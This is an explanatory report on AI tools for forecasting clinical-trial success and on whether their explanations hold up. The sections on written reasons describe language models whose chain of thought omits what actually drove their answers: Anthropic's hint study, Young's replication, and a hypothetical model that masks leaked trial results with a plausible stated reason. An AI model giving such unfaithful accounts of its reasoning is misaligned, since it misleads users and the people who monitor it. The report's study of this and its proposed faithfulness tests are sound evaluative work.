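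Randomising within a trial is much more practical. A sponsor can randomly assign sites to one of two recruitment procedures, or patients to one of two visit schedules, and compare how many people join or drop out. This gives direct evidence about recruitment and retention, though not about whether the drug will meet its endpoint.

Sponsors can't easily randomise eligibility criteria in this way, but they can study patients whom the criteria would have excluded. If those patients received the same treatments in ordinary care, their health records may show how the treatments compared. In this method, called trial emulation, researchers specify the trial they would like to run and then use existing records to imitate it.

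### Trial Pathfinder

The best-known emulation tool for eligibility criteria is Trial Pathfinder, which Liu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021. They studied advanced non-small-cell lung cancer. According to Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, eight in ten patients with the disease did not qualify for trials.

Trial Pathfinder starts with a completed trial and finds patients in health records who received either of the treatments it compared. It keeps those who meet a chosen set S of the trial's criteria and estimates a hazard ratio, HR(S). A value below 1 means that patients on the new treatment died at a lower rate than the others. The tool then calculates a Shapley value for each criterion i by averaging

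HR(S ∪ {i}) − HR(S)

over the possible sets of other criteria, with Shapley's usual weights. The payout is therefore an estimated treatment effect in patients, not a trial-success model's score. If the estimates are right, the result bears directly on whom to enrol.

Liu and colleagues used records of 61,094 patients from 280 American clinics, according to The Stanford Daily's *New AI model could make clinical trials more inclusive* (2021). *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that only about 30% of the patients who had received the treatments met the original criteria. It also reports that relaxing the criteria doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05. Some common criteria, such as laboratory results, had little effect on the hazard ratio.

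A reduction of 0.05 in the hazard ratio would be valuable if it held up in a real trial, because detecting a hazard ratio of 0.75 with 80% power takes about 380 deaths, while detecting 0.70 takes about 250. But the benefit depends on how accurate the emulation is, since doctors decide who gets which treatment and the records may omit their reasons.

A later test on a different cancer shows how inaccurate emulation can be. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* (2024), a study funded by the drug company Sanofi, applied a revised version of the pathfinder to nine phase 3 trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The researchers reweighted patients so that the treatment groups had similar recorded characteristics, and measured how long patients lived without their cancer progressing. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled datasets for each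 trial to see how much the Shapley values varied.

All nine real trials had found a clear benefit from the new treatment. The table compares hazard ratios from some of these trials with those from their emulations. For the emulations, the researchers used Flatiron Health, a database of cancer records, and applied the original criteria as far as the records allowed.

| Trial | Hazard ratio in the trial | Emulated hazard ratio (95% interval) |
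|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | 0.63 | 0.64 (0.39–1.05) |
| POLLUX | 0.37 | 0.68 (0.46–1.01) |
| CASTOR | 0.39 | 1.08 (0.69–1.71) |
| NIMBUS | 0.48 | 1.22 (0.63–2.37) |
| ELOQUENT-2 | 0.70 | 1.59 (0.96–2.66) |

Five of the nine emulations suggested harm, and all nine intervals included a hazard ratio of 1. The emulated ratio differed from the real trial's by an average of 0.43, while relaxing the criteria based on their Shapley values lowered the emulated ratio by an average of 0.12. Some of the error may cancel out when we compare criteria within one database, but we can't assume that all of it does. A criterion's Shapley value is hard to interpret when the emulation doesn't show whether the treatment works.

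Part of the difficulty is missing information. The researchers could apply only 153 of the nine protocols' 344 criteria. About 40% of the Flatiron patients had no recorded score for how well they could carry out daily activities, and the researchers treated these patients as eligible. Recruitment may matter too. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* (2025) suggests that doctors tend to recruit patients with a better outlook regardless of the written criteria. If so, changing the criteria would not reproduce that selection.

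The advice also depended on the database. With records from Optum, a second supplier, the advice was to relax the exclusions for HIV and for earlier heart problems, each in five of eight trials. The Flatiron results for both were inconclusive. The Flatiron data supported keeping the activity score in eight of nine trials, but Optum didn't record that score.

Knapen, van Kruchten and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* that Trial Pathfinder makes it possible to relax criteria without sacrificing safety or statistical robustness. The myeloma study doesn't support such a general claim, because it didn't analyse safety. Its researchers say a safety analysis is needed before anyone removes a criterion.

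Results in lung disease look better. Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven trial design*, adapted the method to one trial in asthma and one in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and found that relaxing the criteria enlarged the sample without changing the estimated treatment effect much. They also calculated E-values, which measure how strongly an unmeasured confounder would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. For example, to explain away a risk ratio of 1.5, the confounder would need risk ratios of about 2.4 with both. They conclude that unmeasured confounding doesn't account for the differences they saw between groups. An E-value can make confounding an unlikely explanation but can't rule it out, because it doesn't show whether such a confounder exists.

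Trial Pathfinder is still a better basis for design advice than SHAP values from a trial-success model, because it estimates treatment effects, which researchers can compare with the results of real trials. Before using its Shapley values, a sponsor could require the emulated trial to reproduce the original trial's result. On the Flatiron data, APOLLO would be the strongest candidate to pass this test, and most of the other eight trials would fail it.

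### Does DeepImagine learn counterfactuals?

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (*DeepImagine*, 2026) forecast a trial's result by starting from a similar past trial and changing one thing at a time. A language model adjusts the past result first for the new trial's enrolment, then for its treatments, then its outcome measure, and finally its eligibility criteria. They call each step a "local counterfactual imagination".

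The forecasts do well on a benchmark of 701 questions about whether one group in a trial would do significantly better than another. None of the trials had released results before 31 August 2025, so the language models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, and always answering "yes" would score about 39. Using seven past trials per forecast, DeepImagine scored 81.2 with specially trained models and 80.8 with GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 72.4 when it simply read the past trials, and HINT scored 55.6.

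Zheng and colleagues state that they call the steps "counterfactual" in a procedural sense, not in the sense formalised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In Pearl's sense, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen, if one thing had been different.

The training data come closest to supporting the stronger sense for treatments, because they include 57,000 pairs of results from different groups within the same trial. The trials were randomised, so the difference between two groups is good evidence of an average causal effect in the patients enrolled. Another 82,000 pairs compare two outcome measures in the same group. These show what the trial would have reported with a different measure, provided the choice of measure didn't affect who enrolled or how the trial ran.

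The training data contain no such pairs for enrolment and eligibility, which sponsors often want to change. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5 two similar trials with known results and asked it to invent the intermediate results that would connect them. The total difference between the known results is real, but its division among the four factors is GPT-5's estimate. Any difference due to something else, such as the trials' phases, sponsors or countries, also has to be assigned to one of those factors. The trained model could therefore learn GPT-5's estimates of the effects of eligibility criteria, along with this confounding.

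The benchmark can't detect this because it checks only the final forecast. Errors in the enrolment and eligibility steps could cancel out or be too small to change a yes-or-no answer. The gain from working in steps is also less certain than it appears from the headline scores. GPT-5 scored 76.2 with one past trial, which was not a statistically significant improvement over reading the past trials. The improvement was statistically significant with seven different past trials.

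Zheng and colleagues argue that real pairs for enrolment and eligibility don't exist because someone would have to run another version of the same trial. Subsets of a completed trial can partly substitute for them. If a trial enrolled patients aged 18 to 85, its results for those under 75 show roughly what a stricter age limit would have produced. Results for a random half of the patients show what a smaller trial might have found. Researchers with patient-level data could compare the model's eligibility and enrolment steps with these results. This would test only narrower criteria and smaller trials, so a sponsor hoping to relax a criterion would still need evidence about the patients it excluded.

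## Interpretable models and reasons written by language models

Many of the problems described so far arise because one method makes the forecast and another explains it afterwards. Developers can avoid this by building a model that people can read directly, or by asking a language model to make the forecast and write down its reasons. People can see how a readable model's inputs produced the score, though the inputs may still be wrong or unclear. Written reasons are easier to follow, but they need testing as much as attributions do.

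### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model completely, people could use it and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

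A simple model can match another model's outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the tool's scores, included race as an input, and accused the tool of depending on race. But the tool may have used only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Mota's copy of MMCTO agreed with the original on 87% of trials, but it may also rely on different factors from the original.

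The argument is strongest against copies like these. A Shapley value is a comparison with the background data, not a copy of the model, so it can be exactly right while leaving out a great deal. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions", which seems fair.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and we rely on human experts whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached their judgements. In defending explanations as useful, they largely concede Rudin's point about faithfulness.

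Rudin also calls it a "myth" that readable models must be less accurate. When the data are structured and the features are meaningful, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from reading the results, which revealed data errors they could then correct.

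*Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) agrees that readable models are preferable for simple structured data, but notes that some of the most important medical uses of AI involve complex data such as scans. Trial protocols contain both kinds of data. Phase and planned enrolment fit easily into a table, but eligibility criteria, which are prose, and drugs, which are molecules, do not.

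### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

Here p is the predicted probability of success, so the left side is the log-odds. β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that gives one input's contribution at each of its values. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line.

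Suppose the curve for the number of sites is −0.4 at 5 sites, +0.3 at 20 and +0.1 at 50, and a trial with 20 sites has total log-odds of 0.4, or a 60% chance of success. With 50 sites, the total would be 0.2, or 55%. The user can read this change from the curve, so the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for single attributions doesn't arise.

An explainable boosting machine learns these curves with small decision trees, each of which can use only one input:

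1. Every curve starts flat, and the constant is set so that the model predicts the overall success rate.
2. The algorithm fits a small tree on the first input to the remaining errors and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the first curve.
3. It does the same for each of the other inputs, then returns to the first and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times.
4. It adds up all the trees for each input, which gives that input's finished curve.

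Most versions then add a limited number of terms that depend on two inputs, which users can view as heat maps.

Training a readable model still involves dividing credit between overlapping inputs. Suppose large sponsors always use many sites, their trials score 30 points higher than the rest, and, for simplicity, the model predicts the score directly. Suppose also that training steps alternate between the sponsor's curve and the sites' curve, starting with the sponsor's. If each step corrects 1% of the remaining error, the sponsor's curve ends up with 15.1 of the 30 points and the sites' curve with 14.9. If each step corrects all of the error, the sponsor's curve gets all 30. Both models are readable and make identical forecasts for these trials, so a reader shouldn't treat either split as a fact about trials.

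Confounding also remains a problem. In the earlier example, the number of sites had no effect on success, but an additive model given only that number would still have a rising curve.

A model can also have too many curves to read. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, while Halimi and colleagues' explainable boosting machine for TrialsBank took more than 180 inputs. One remedy is to penalise size during training by minimising

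share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of terms.

With λ = 0.01, the model gains a term only if the term raises training accuracy by at least one percentage point. Rudin acknowledges that finding the best small model can require a lot of computation and expertise.

### How AutoCT builds a table from text

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOCT*, who are not the team behind Trial Pathfinder, use language models to turn trial documents into table columns for a conventional model. Their system, AutoCT, starts with only each trial's registry number and outcome, and works in five steps:

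1. **Propose.** One language model lists features that might predict success in general. Another studies three successful and three failed trials and suggests what contributed to each result. AutoCT merges the two lists.
2. **Plan.** A language model writes instructions for computing each feature and specifies the form its values should take.
3. **Build.** One agent searches medical papers and ClinicalTrials.gov for evidence about each trial. Another converts the evidence into feature values, or leaves a value blank if the evidence is unclear.
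4. **Predict.** An ordinary program trains a logistic regression and two models that combine many decision trees.
5. **Revise.** Language models look at the accuracy, the importance of each feature and a few wrong forecasts, then suggest adding, refining or removing features.

Each suggestion becomes a branch in a search tree. AutoCT decides which branch to explore next by choosing the highest value of

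q/n + α √( ln N / n ),

where q is the branch's total score so far, n is how often the search has visited it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and α is 1. Suppose the parent has five visits. A branch with four visits and an average score of 0.70 gets 1.33, while a branch with one visit and a score of 0.65 gets 1.92. The search therefore tries the less explored branch next. After at most ten rounds, AutoCT keeps the features that worked best on 100 validation trials. One run costs about $150.

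The table shows ROC-AUCs from the paper. MMFusion is a deep network trained on the same benchmark as AutoCT. The figures for logistic regression and HINT come from an older dataset, so they are only roughly comparable with the other two. HINT's phase 1 figure is again far below the one in its 2021 preprint.

| Model | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.520 | 0.587 | 0.650 |
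| HINT | 0.576 | 0.645 | 0.723 |
| MMFusion | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.741 |
| AutoCT | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.702 |

MMFusion did better than AutoCT in every phase, so Liu and colleagues are generous in describing AutoCT as on par with or better than the best existing methods. AutoCT's figures come from only 100 test trials per phase, so each could be off by about 0.1 in either direction. Chance could explain the gaps in phases 1 and 3, but probably not the one in phase 2. Still, AutoCT achieved these results with 100 training trials per phase, from a benchmark with 24,468 in total.

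The paper also has a chart in which accuracy tends to rise with more rounds of search. The chart averages the five models that scored best on the test trials, and more rounds produce more models to choose from, so that average would tend to rise even if the search were no better than random.

### Whether AutoCT's features mean what they say

People can inspect AutoCT's final step when it is a logistic regression with readable coefficients, but not when it uses hundreds of trees. Liu and colleagues use SHAP to explain their example forecasts. AutoCT gave one phase 1 cancer trial a 20% chance of success, which they attribute partly to the strictness of its eligibility criteria.

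In the paper's example, the agent is told to measure "strictness" by counting the eligibility criteria that impose "specific limitations on who can participate". Nearly every criterion does this, so the feature may mostly measure how long the list is. A sponsor who raised an upper age limit from 65 to 75 would make the trial less strict without changing the count.

The agents can also fill in values wrongly. For one dengue vaccine trial, the research agent found that the vaccine was given both under the skin and into the skin, but the building agent recorded only the first. The agent was also supposed to record the success rate of earlier phase 1 trials in the same area. It used five dengue trials, only one of which was phase 1, and recorded 100%. In another trial, the primary outcome was the maximum tolerated dose, a common aim in phase 1. The agent left this feature blank because the outcome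 didn't fit any of the listed categories.

Small error rates in individual features add up. The paper's example plan for phase 1 has 15 features. If each were correct 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, fewer than half of the trials would have all 15 correct. A reader could follow the final calculation perfectly and still get a wrong account of the trial because some of the features were wrong.

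AutoCT has more safeguards against leakage than most of the models described above. It blocks papers published after a trial began and excludes other trials that started after that date. But a trial that started before that date and finished after it could pass this filter with its result attached. Liu and colleagues also list "actual patient accrual" among the features AutoCT recovered. If that number comes from the final registry record, AutoCT has the same enrolment problem that Mota's and Favita's projects probably have.

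Developers could check the extraction by having two people fill in the same features by hand for 100 trials, then giving the model their values and measuring how much its forecasts change. Liu and colleagues leave separate tests of each component and expert review of the features to future work.

### Concept bottlenecks and COMPASS

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that converts its inputs into scores for named concepts, then makes its prediction from those scores alone. Halimi and colleagues' model is not one, because its final step also receives all the original inputs.

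COMPASS, published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2026, uses a concept bottleneck to predict how individual patients will respond to immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer. According to Consultant360's summary, *COMPASS AI Model Predicts Immunotherapy Response*, it condenses the activity of 15,672 genes in a tumour sample into 43 concepts about the tumour and the surrounding immune cells, plus a marker for the type of cancer. Its developers evaluated it on 1,133 patients in 16 groups, each time training it on 15 groups and testing it on the other. Its average accuracy was 8.5% higher than the next-best method's.

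Hashim, Soboczenski and Cairns (2026), in *BioCOMPASS*, retrained COMPASS on the eight groups whose data they could obtain. The retrained model had an accuracy of 63.1% and a ROC-AUC of 0.71. Predicting "no response" for every patient in the original 16 groups would have been right about 69.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because response rates differ between groups, but it suggests COMPASS is far from reliable for individual patients.

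The concept scores also need checking. Hashim and colleagues point out that COMPASS does not compare them with independent biological measurements during training. In the version they retrained, training it to predict response also adjusts the concept layer, so a score labelled as one type of immune cell could come to include other information that predicts response.

The modified model, BioCOMPASS, is trained to make its concepts agree with measured biomarkers. It also receives the drug's molecular target as input. Accuracy rose to 70.0% and ROC-AUC to 0.74, but the drug information contributed most to the improvement. The training compares the biomarkers with a learned combination of the concepts, so an individual concept's score could still fail to match its label.

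COMPASS's concept scores can suggest mechanisms of drug resistance to investigate, but they can't establish them, although *Towards Precision Oncology*, a review, credits the model with identifying such mechanisms. In one group of patients with bladder and related cancers, 86% of the predicted responders were alive after a year, compared with 40% of the others. As Consultant360 notes, the study had no comparison group that received other treatments. The predicted responders might have lived longer on any drug, so the difference doesn't show how much they benefited from the one they received.

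### Why written reasons can be unfaithful

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. DeepImagine's forecasts, which adjust a past trial's result one factor at a time, also come with written steps. A clinician can read these steps without knowing what a Shapley value is.

A language model learns to write from human text, and further training usually rewards good answers. Neither requires the written reasons to match the calculations behind the answer. Suppose a model's training data included a report that a drug's trial failed. When a sponsor asks about the trial, the model might predict failure because of that report but write that the planned enrolment was too small. The reason would be plausible and the forecast correct, but the text would hide that the result had leaked into the training data.

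### Testing reasons with hints

Researchers often test whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful by asking the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a claim that a professor favours it. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account should mention the hint.

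Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, training rewards led models to use hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

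Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint about how they had supposedly answered before (35.5%) and most likely to acknowledge an answer obtained through unauthorised access (79.4%).

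These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Another method, which first searched for telltale phrases, gave an average of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% with the first method and 97.3% with the second. A model can mention the professor and then claim to have reached the answer independently, so counting mentions probably makes the reasoning look more faithful than it is.

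Faithfulness rates for DeepSeek-R1 are hard to compare across studies. Young's main method gave 74.8%, while Anthropic's gave 39%. Young suggests the rate was higher because the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59% on its own test, but only 7% for a DeepSeek model that wasn't trained in step-by-step reasoning. Written reasoning can therefore be informative, but much more so for some models than for others.

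A model's written reasoning can be useful without being complete. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning may help people monitor a model even if it doesn't fully match the model's calculations. A reviewer who reads that a forecast relied on a press release has learned something important. But if the reasoning doesn't mention a press release, the reviewer can't conclude that the model didn't use one.

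Users may also see only the final answer. A keyword search found that models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, so many may have given a short answer without reasons. Either way, a sponsor who wants to check a forecast should ask for the full reasoning.

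*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each answer with different reasons. For example, a sponsor could ask whether trial A is more likely to succeed than trial B, then whether B is more likely to succeed than A. If the model answers yes both times, at least one of its explanations leaves out what led to that answer.

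### Testing a trial forecast's reasons

Developers could adapt the hint test to trial forecasts. They would choose trials whose results appeared after the model's training data ended, so that the model couldn't have learned the outcomes. For each trial, they would flip a coin to choose 90% or 10%, then add a sentence to the protocol saying that an outside adviser puts the chance of success at that number. If the forecasts moved toward the adviser's number but the reasons rarely mentioned the advice, users should not rely on those reasons to show what influenced a forecast.

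Developers can also test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. If the model writes that a planned enrolment of 100 lowered its forecast, changing the number to 300 should raise the forecast. If it doesn't, the stated reason is doubtful, although other parts of the protocol may still suggest a small trial. Developers should therefore edit those parts too. They should also repeat each forecast several times, because a language model's answers can vary between runs.

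Like faithful attributions, reasons that pass these tests only describe how the model reached its forecast, so they are not a guide to redesigning a trial. If the model has read good causal evidence, such as a randomised study of recruitment methods, the sponsor should ask for that evidence and judge it directly.

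## How explanations affect the people who decide

A faithful explanation doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. A drug developer might misread it, ignore it, or trust the forecast just because it comes with an explanation. Researchers test this by giving people the same predictions with and without explanations and comparing their decisions. On average, people have made little better decisions with explanations than with the predictions alone, and in some of the largest studies explanations didn't help them notice when a prediction was wrong.

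### Better judgement or more agreement

Suppose a reviewer and a model disagree about 100 trials, and the model is right about 60 of them. If the reviewer sides with the model half the time, whether or not it is right, 50 of the final decisions will be right. If a persuasive but uninformative explanation leads the reviewer to side with the model 80% of the time, 56 will be right: 48 where the reviewer accepts a correct forecast and 8 where the reviewer rejects a wrong one. Accuracy goes up, but the reviewer now accepts 32 of the model's 40 wrong forecasts instead of 20.

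A useful explanation leads reviewers to follow correct forecasts more often than wrong ones, so a study must include wrong forecasts to test for this. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases where the advice was correct. In those cases, anything that makes people agree with the advice more often will improve their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have reduced accuracy.

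### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The participants saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some could see how the model calculated the predictions. The simpler of two versions of the model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. This formula was the model itself, so it was a completely faithful explanation.

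The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it at about $1.5 million, which was far too high because the formula adds value for extra bathrooms no matter how few bedrooms there are. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's workings gave estimates closer to this price than people who couldn't. The published statistics imply a gap of about $37,000, or 0.19 standard deviations, which is small. The gap was about 0.35 standard deviations in the second and fourth experiments.

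There was no such gap in the third experiment, where participants estimated the price of every apartment before they saw the model. This may have made them look more closely at each one. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, people who saw the formula did not do significantly worse than those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

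Seeing the simple formula helped people predict the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw a more complex model whose workings were hidden. Both groups would have done better if they had copied their model's predictions exactly.

These participants were members of the public, and a clinical-trial specialist might spot an odd case more quickly. Still, a trial-success tool could easily copy both remedies by asking reviewers for their own estimate before showing the forecast, and by warning them when a protocol looks unlike the trials in the training data.

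### Data scientists and planted faults

Experts can misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP plots of a model made of decision trees, and others used a generalised additive model, whose curves they could read directly.

The researchers had built six problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so the predictions jumped at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. One participant wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

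Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average, but they could have worked out two of the six without the plots. Most realised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, and that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve it. The other four problems were faults in the data, and participants caught these in only 11 of 44 opportunities. Everyone had an explanation tool, so the study can't show whether people would have found more or fewer faults without one.

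Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on a single-prediction plot measured, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Many thought it was the model's prediction or the true answer. Mota seems to have made a similar mistake when reading SHAP values for MMCTO. People who used the additive model read its plots more accurately than SHAP users did, which partly supports Rudin's preference for readable models.

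The researchers showed about half of the survey participants plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. As a simple check, a drug company could ask its staff what "+12 for number of sites" means before they use such numbers in a decision.

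### Clinicians and a biased model

The best-known medical study, published by Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2023, tested whether explanations protect people from a model that has learned a bad shortcut. Malcom and Smith describe the experiment in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, written for the University of Michigan, where the study's researchers work.

The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, their diagnoses were correct about 73% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to see explanations along with the model's predictions. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had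 influenced the model.

Some of the models were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The table combines figures from Malcom and Smith with the effect of explaining the biased models. Healthcare Dive reports that this effect was 2.3 points and not statistically significant.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
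| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.0 |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common in patients over 80. Users could therefore see evidence of the bias, but most of the harm it caused remained. The study doesn't rule out a small benefit from the heat maps, but a benefit that small would not protect users from a badly biased model.

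It might be easier to notice when a trial-success model relies on an input it shouldn't use. A clinician has to work out that a highlighted bone in an image stands for old age, whereas an attribution for tabular data would list "age" with a large number beside it. But the reviewer would still have to realise that this is a problem, which is harder when the input looks reasonable, as enrolment does.

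### Average effects and some benefits

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) is a meta-analysis of many studies of explainable AI (XAI). People who received both predictions and explanations did better on average than people with no support, but only slightly better than people who received predictions alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself.

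The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a typical result. When 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's predictions, then to 88.5% with SmoothGrad explanations. The second increase was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three stages in order, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or a second look at the scans.

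The review also covers an experiment in which 118 non-experts received either counterfactual explanations or ones produced by LIME or another attribution method. The counterfactual explanations scored best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but higher trust is only an improvement if the predictions are reliable.

Some studies have found clearer benefits. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made predictions for pay and could hand any of them over to an AI system. Some first received an explanation of how the system made predictions in general. This improved their sense of which predictions they could make well themselves, and they delegated more often and more effectively. A drug company could likewise use explanations to help its analysts decide which forecasts to leave to the model.

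An explanation can help even when the prediction is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* tested members of the public who were reading radiology reports. In some cases, a reader who had first answered incorrectly found the right answer after seeing the explanation of an incorrect prediction. The explanation may have drawn the reader's attention to a relevant passage that the AI system had misjudged.

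### Nobody seems to have tested drug-development teams

No controlled study appears to have tested whether explanations of a trial-success model improve a drug company's decisions. Results from hospitals may not carry over, because a diagnosis is often one person's judgement and may be confirmed within days, whereas decisions about trials usually involve several people, some with a stake in the programme, and the result may take years.

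A company or university could run a first study with past trials. It would recruit people who plan trials, show them protocols whose outcomes they don't know, and ask them to estimate each trial's chance of success. One group would receive no forecast, a second would receive only the forecast, and a third would receive the forecast and its attribution.

A fourth group would receive the forecast with a scrambled attribution, with the numbers assigned to the wrong inputs. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used this kind of control, showing doctors shuffled explanations of insulin doses without telling them. If planners did equally well with real and scrambled attributions, any gain from the real ones probably wouldn't come from the information they give about the model.

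The study should be fairly large and include enough wrong forecasts to measure how often people reject them. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% with 80% power takes about 1,250 independent judgements per group, or 50 people judging 25 trials each. The number needed would be higher in practice because judgements by the same person tend to resemble one another.

### Validation or explanation

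Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanations can't reassure a doctor that a particular prediction is right. They recommend rigorously testing the model's accuracy on new cases instead, including cases from other places. They also caution against requiring explanations for models used in clinical care.

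The user studies mostly support them. If people can't reliably use an explanation to tell a good prediction from a bad one, a company would do better to find out how often the model is right, and for which kinds of trial.

The main reply is that explanations help developers find faults before anyone relies on the model. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites earlier work in which people who understood a system better were better at debugging it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the model's formula and seeing that it would overvalue bathrooms. The same formula hampered their participants, but the researchers knew what to look for and had time to test their suspicion. Ghassemi and colleagues also accept that explanations can help with troubleshooting and auditing a model.

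Much of the remaining disagreement depends on how good the validation is. A model that relies on leaked enrolment figures will pass validation if the test trials contain the same leakage. A developer who saw a large attribution for enrolment might catch the problem quickly. However, Kaur and colleagues' study of data scientists shows that we can't count on this.

Forecasts made before trials start would expose the leakage without any explanation of the model's predictions, but they take a long time to check. If a model is right about 70% of the time, measuring its accuracy to within 5 percentage points requires about 320 completed trials. Testing on archived registry entries, as suggested earlier, is quicker but less convincing for a language model, which may have read about the results during training.

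### What regulators ask for

Regulators have published several documents on AI in drug development, but the main ones don't set binding rules for how a company decides whether to run a trial.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. A government database still listed it as a draft in July 2026. According to Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence*, the guidance sets out seven steps for showing that a model is credible. A company first defines the question and how it will use the model, and later plans and carries out an assessment of the model's credibility for that use.

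The draft only covers AI that supports regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, so it normally would not apply to a company's private decision to fund or cancel a trial. It could apply if the company used the model's output as evidence in a submission to FDA, for example to justify the trial's eligibility criteria.

In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten principles for good AI practice in drug development. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the principles recommend matching precautions to the level of risk throughout a product's life. They are broad enough to be relevant to a trial-success model, but FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* says companies "can consider" them, so they don't oblige a company to validate or explain its internal forecasts.

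The European document that deals most directly with feature attribution is Annex 22, a proposed addition to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. The EU published the draft on 7 July 2025 and invited comments until 7 October, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025). *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) lists explanations by SHAP or LIME among the draft's requirements, along with proof that the test data are independent of the training data.

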